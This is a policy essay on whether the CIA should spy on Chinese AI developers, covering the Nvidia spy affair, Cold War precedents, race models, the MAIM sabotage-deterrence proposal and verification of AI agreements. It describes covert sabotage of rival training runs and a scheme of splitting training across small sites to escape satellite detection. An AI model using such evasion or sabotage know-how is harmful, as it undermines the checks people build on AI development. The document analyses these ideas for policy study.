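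Those are much stronger reasons to hesitate before restricting Nvidia's sales than to avoid warning Jensen Huang. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, he said he had never received a "defensive intelligence briefing" about her. In such a briefing, which requires almost no resources, officials privately tell a person that a foreign service may be targeting them. In 2015 the FBI gave one to Representative Eric Swalwell about a suspected Chinese agent who had helped raise money for his campaign, and he cut off contact with her.

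In an article that AlterNet republished as *Congress ignoring biggest question in the Trump pal scandal* (2026), a counterintelligence expert asked why the FBI and CIA had not stepped in. Perhaps officials feared that Trump's friend would tell the woman involved and end the surveillance. But if they trusted him that little, they should have reviewed his security clearance in May instead of letting him fly to Beijing with the president. The testimony is self-serving, but the government could easily contradict it if it were false.

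Jensen Huang could also have reported the relationship himself, but he testified that his lawyers had advised him not to, according to *CIA director pressed on Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's security clearance, China concerns* (Sinkewicz, 2026). Ratcliffe said Huang should have disclosed it while he held a clearance. When asked what would happen to a US official in the same position, Ratcliffe replied, "Probably the same thing that's happening to Jensen right now."

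The agencies had found the relationship and senior officials had the memo, so a larger class of CIA officers would not have fixed these problems. More information might have helped if Trump doubted that Alice Huang was a spy, but by his own account the warning made little impression on him.

The same thing could happen to reports from sources in Chinese companies. Suppose these sources supply 50 reports a year that ought to change a decision, and officials act on ten of them. If the CIA doubled its sources, officials might act on 20, but twice as many engineers would risk prison. If officials instead acted on 20 of the original 50, the United States would gain as much without endangering anyone else.

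## Whether spying on AI developers makes the US–China rivalry safer

Good intelligence about Chinese AI developers could stop American leaders from panicking about a Chinese lead that doesn't exist. They could also use it to check whether China was keeping an agreement to limit AI, but the two countries have no such agreement yet. Spying also does harm, and the best-documented harms come from the hunt for spies and from getting caught.

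### The missile gap

The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is the usual example of intelligence calming a technological rivalry. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies then predicted that the Soviets could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this belief by boasting about his factories, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the claim that the United States was falling behind.

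In June 1961 an official estimate still put the number of Soviet launchers at 50 to 100. That September the agencies cut the figure to 10 to 25. The true number was probably about four, while the United States had several dozen.

Photographs from the first spy satellites provided most of the evidence. Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who spied for the CIA and British intelligence, told them in 1961 that Khrushchev was bluffing. His reports helped analysts trust the photographs, but they could not have settled the question alone, because he might have been lying or unaware of some launch sites. The Soviet Union executed him in 1963.

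The example supports the case for spying less than it first seems to. The false alarm also came from intelligence, because analysts who knew about a few test launches had to guess how many missiles the factories were making. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, defended the highest guesses. The correction did not stop the American buildup, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In October 1961 a Pentagon official made clear publicly that Washington knew it was ahead, and some historians think this embarrassment helped persuade Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba.

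AI progress is also harder to measure than a missile force. A launcher has one purpose and takes a long time to build, so a photograph stays useful for months. A data center may be used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions, and it can switch between the two in a day. Human sources would therefore matter more than they did in 1961, and their reports would be harder to check.

### Accurate reports and false alarms

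Accurate information can also make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team can move faster by taking fewer safety precautions, and the winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster. In this model, the danger grows as the teams learn more about each other's capabilities.

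In an invented example, an American developer thinks it is about six months ahead and plans four months of safety tests. If a spy reports that the lead is ten months, the developer still runs four months of tests, because it doesn't need more. If the spy reports a two-month lead, the developer cuts the tests to one month. If the two reports are equally likely, better information reduces the average testing time from four months to two and a half.

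The model assumes that winning is very valuable and that the teams can't make a deal. If they could agree to slow down together, knowing that the race was close might persuade both to do so. The result is still a good reason to doubt that intelligence alone calms a race. Even knowing that one is ahead can be used as a reason to go faster. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American developers needed to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

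Spying can also feed a fear that leaders already have. In 1981 the KGB told its officers abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack, such as lights on late in government ministries. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who secretly worked for Britain, said his colleagues sent in alarming reports they did not believe, because Moscow expected them. A CIA officer whose superiors want to hear about Chinese breakthroughs could face similar pressure.

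But Gordievsky's case is also one of the best arguments for human sources. He told the British that Soviet leaders really feared an attack, which many Western officials had dismissed as propaganda. A source at a Chinese AI company could similarly report that its managers are rushing because they think an American company is about to pull far ahead. American officials could then try to reassure them.

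### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, give spying a more ambitious role. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They propose a deterrent called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, modeled on nuclear deterrence:

1. A state that tries to dominate the world through AI endangers every other state. It may lose control of the AI, or keep control and use it against them.
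2. Rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, by secretly spoiling its training runs or, in the extreme, bombing its data centers.
3. Each state knows this, so none makes the attempt.

The second step requires rivals to notice the project in time. The plan calls for "(cyber) espionage" to detect dangerous projects and for greater transparency about data centers. It doesn't depend on human sources for detection, though it includes the possibility of insiders tampering with a project. Hendrycks and colleagues describe monitoring rival projects and choosing a threshold for action as "wicked" problems, meaning open-ended ones that governments can't solve once and for all.

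The threshold matters because sabotage based on bad intelligence could start the conflict that deterrence is supposed to prevent. If China has 40 large AI projects and one is a dangerous bid for dominance, an intelligence service that recognizes it 90% of the time and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones will raise about five alarms, four of them false. If human sources then confirm 90% of true alarms and 20% of false ones, about half of the confirmed alarms will be real, which is much better but still a poor basis for attacking a data center.

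Deterrence also has to work in both directions. American developers are ahead, so China has at least as much reason to fear an American bid as the United States has to fear a Chinese one. The plan therefore implies that the United States should want Chinese intelligence to see enough of OpenAI's and Anthropic's work to rule out such a bid. But a spy who sees enough of a project to judge it may also be able to copy the model. Agreed inspections of data centers would be much safer for both sides than a Chinese agent on the research staff.

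*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if developers protected their projects very well against hacking and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, and the situation would become dangerously unstable. The security measures that stop China from stealing a model also make quiet sabotage harder, so deterrence would probably work worst when the most valuable projects were best guarded. Deterrence might still discourage a government from announcing a race for dominance, but it isn't a good reason for the CIA to recruit more engineers.

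### Checking an agreement

The case for spying is stronger where the two governments have agreed on limits. In their 1972 arms agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means" of checking compliance, which mainly meant satellites, but they made no such promise about human spies.

Satellites could not verify compliance with the treaty banning biological weapons, which the two countries signed the same year. The Soviet Union broke it through Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and employed tens of thousands of people. An anthrax outbreak in 1979 made American officials suspicious, but they had no inside account until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. His defection shows how valuable a human source can be, but it came 17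 years after the treaty. AI is like biology in being hard to monitor by satellite, because the same building and equipment can serve a permitted or a forbidden project.

Suppose the United States and China banned training runs of more than 10²⁷ calculations. A company with 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second, would need more than nine months to reach the limit. Those chips would draw about 140 megawatts, so analysts could find the data center in satellite images. If the company divided the work among ten sites, training would be slower, but each site would look like an ordinary 14-megawatt data center. An engineer who coordinated the sites would know that they were all training the same model.

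Two papers on verification give people a limited part:

- Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, review ten ways to detect forbidden training or secret data centers. Whistleblowers are one. The others are technical or administrative, and include satellite images, energy use, customs data, inspections and chips that report their location.
- Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent approaches. One uses security features inside chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programs. They warn that many of the devices don't exist yet or haven't had serious testing.

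| Proposal | What it asks of people | What it leaves to technical checks |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Some sabotage by insiders; no stated need for human sources to detect projects | Hacking, surveillance of projects, data-center transparency |
| Wasil and colleagues | Reports from whistleblowers; inspectors where a state admits them | Satellites, energy and trade data, chip tracking |
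| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblowing and other checks that rely on staff | Chip security features and attached monitors |

Under a good agreement between the two countries, an engineer could report a violation to inspectors from both, with legal protection and without revealing anything else. A CIA source, by contrast, breaks Chinese law and tells one side whatever it asks. China's counter-espionage law has no obvious exception for whistleblowers, so an agreement would have to create one.

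CIA recruitment could make that harder to negotiate. If Chinese officials expected the agency to approach anyone who used the reporting channel, they would either refuse to set one up or monitor everyone who used it. The CIA would probably help verification more by promising to leave whistleblowers alone than by recruiting a few of them. It could still look for secret sites that neither inspectors nor whistleblowers knew about, and human sources would be most useful for that.

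### Retaliation

*The Case for Economic Espionage* (2026) argues that the United States once had more to lose than to gain from governments spying for their own companies, but no longer does. It cites the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which counted 224 incidents of Chinese-sponsored espionage against the United States between 2000 and 2023. More than half targeted commercial technology.

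The count shows that American restraint did not stop China from stealing. But the old argument for restraint still holds for AI, because the United States has the best models and so loses more than China does if both sides steal freely.

The remarks by Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, would probably not provoke much extra spying, because China was already trying hard. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in July 2026, seven weeks before the speech, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with Chinese technology theft. A Chinese service that could get a leading American model's weights would very likely have taken them without the speech.

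Retaliation against American companies in China is a more plausible danger. Three days after the speech, the Commerce Ministry said that China had "ample means" to respond and would use the Counter-Espionage Law to punish offenders severely, Xinhua reported. In March 2023, Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of the Mintz Group, an American company that investigates businesses for investors, and detained five Chinese employees. A raid on an American chip supplier would probably also hurt local staff most. No raid or arrest is known to have resulted from Ellis's speech, though China could open a case without giving its real reason.

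The ministry also accused Washington of ignoring its own limits, citing the trade-secret clauses of the 2014 directive and the 2022 order in a statement that Xinhua published in Chinese. The accusation is legally weak, because neither clause now restricts the CIA's human sources and Ellis did not say the agency would give secrets to American companies. It is more effective as diplomacy, because few foreign readers will look up the scope of the order.

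Trump has made American complaints about Chinese spying harder to make. "They say, oh, they spy on us. Well, we spy on them too," he said in remarks that *'We Spy Better Than China'* (2026) published on 19 November. The admission is at least honest and may ease tensions, but Chinese officials are now likely to quote it back when American diplomats protest about stolen chip designs.

### Scientists under suspicion

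The clearest evidence of harm comes from the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department ran from November 2018 to February 2022. The department set it up to fight trade secret theft and other Chinese espionage, but in many later cases prosecutors accused academics of hiding Chinese funding or posts and did not allege spying.

MIT Technology Review examined 77 of the program's cases in 2021. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and only about a quarter had been convicted by then, though some cases were still open and some defendants were out of reach in China. Only 19 of the cases involved charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a year after his arrest. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee after a jury failed to agree.

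Matthew Olsen, the official who ended the program, said he had found no evidence that prejudice drove the prosecutions. But he accepted that the program had created a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently.

*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie and colleagues, 2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities shortly before and after the program ended. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as researchers, 61% had thought about leaving the country, and 45% of those who had won federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more. Frightened people may have been more likely to answer, and anti-Asian violence during the pandemic probably explains some of the fear. But scientists also acted on their fear. About 1,400 moved from American to Chinese institutions in 2021, 22% more than the year before.

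The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, slightly more than in the United States. If a few dozen of the best left for Chinese companies, the loss could easily outweigh anything the CIA learned from a source in one of those companies.

However, the program was a response to Chinese spying, so it is evidence about careless counterintelligence, not about the effects of CIA operations in China. Those operations would first affect scientists in China, especially people who had studied or worked in America. A researcher who returned to Shanghai from California may have trouble convincing a security officer that her old colleagues are only friends. American scientists of Chinese descent would suffer indirectly if China retaliated and the FBI then started looking harder for Chinese agents.

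The CIA has its own reason to want these scientists treated fairly. It needs Mandarin speakers who understand chips and engineers who will trust an American, and a program that frightened both groups would make its work harder.

### Secrecy and contact on AI safety

American AI companies are becoming more secretive, mainly because they fear foreign spies. Constantin, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI restricts parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and that Meta keeps other staff out of the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab, which even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles monitoring its own employees, and has warned investors about job applicants with false identities.

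Most of this is sensible, because a stolen model could end up with a military or a criminal group. But a closely watched employee may hesitate to tell a regulator that managers have skipped a safety test. Companies can reduce this hesitation by giving staff a protected way to contact the government. In China, where the state already restricts some AI researchers' travel, more CIA recruitment gives officials another reason to tighten control.

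Spying especially threatens contact between safety researchers, because a Chinese expert who can explain at an international workshop how a company tests its models is also someone the CIA would want as a source. Leading Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, have held meetings on AI dangers since 2023. The September remarks are not known to have ended any such contact, but the public would not know if researchers had quietly declined invitations.

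The CIA has caused this kind of damage before. While searching for Osama bin Laden in Pakistan, it organized a fake vaccination campaign to collect DNA from the people in his compound. After this became public in 2011, militants used it to justify attacks on health workers, and vaccination fell most in districts where Islamist parties were strong. In 2014 the White House disclosed that the CIA had promised not to use vaccination programs or their workers in operations again.

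A similar public promise about AI safety meetings would limit the CIA only slightly. The agency would lose some chances to meet Chinese researchers, but it could still approach chip engineers at trade fairs. Chinese officials might not believe the promise, but a researcher in Beijing could still show it to a suspicious superior.

### The September remarks and the Trump–Xi talks

Before Ellis spoke, Trump and Xi had already agreed to start an official dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. Bessent said during that visit that the two sides would set up a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

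Ellis made his remarks on 8 September, about two weeks before Xi's state visit to Washington, and the Commerce Ministry protested on 11 September. CNA wrote that the remarks heightened tensions ahead of the leaders' meeting. But preparations went ahead. Bessent spent part of the weekend of 19 and 20 September working with Chinese officials on a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the economic and trade consultations "candid, in-depth and constructive".

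Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua confirmed in *Urgent* (2026) that both governments then announced the incident channel and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a round due in November. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that they also extended their trade truce by two months and agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises.

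So the remarks had no visible effect on whether the talks took place or what they produced. They might have made Chinese officials less willing to share technical details, but expectations were already low. Shortly before the visit, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) predicted in *AI Safety* that there would be little agreement on AI. The result was modest. It set no limits on AI development, and Berkowitz notes that the announcement left unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the new channel.

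By November, the Nvidia affair had made Chinese spying front-page news, and The Straits Times' *Spy scandal and midterm defeat heat up Trump's Asia visit* (2026) reported that the affair had raised the stakes of Trump and Xi's next meeting. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened controls on AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen three days later. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said that the spying allegations did not come up and that the two leaders agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

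Bessent had an incentive to describe the trip as a success, and Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained. Still, the agreement went further than the one Xi made with Biden in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Before the trip, Bessent had said that the two governments also expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such exchanges could give each side some of the reassurance it now seeks through spying, without the risk of informants being imprisoned.

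Governments can ignore a speech about spying much more easily than a captured spy. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and caught its pilot, and Khrushchev walked out of a summit in Paris two weeks later. The U-2 flights had been one of the best sources of evidence on Soviet missiles. In May 2014 China suspended a joint working group on cybersecurity after the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies. The public evidence made it hard for Soviet and Chinese leaders to carry on as if nothing had happened, even if the spying did not surprise them.

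The more officers and sources the CIA has, the more likely it is that another spying case will become public. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026. If the Ministry of State Security arrested a CIA source at a leading AI company that week and showed him on television, Xi would find it much harder to send experts to discuss model testing with the Americans.
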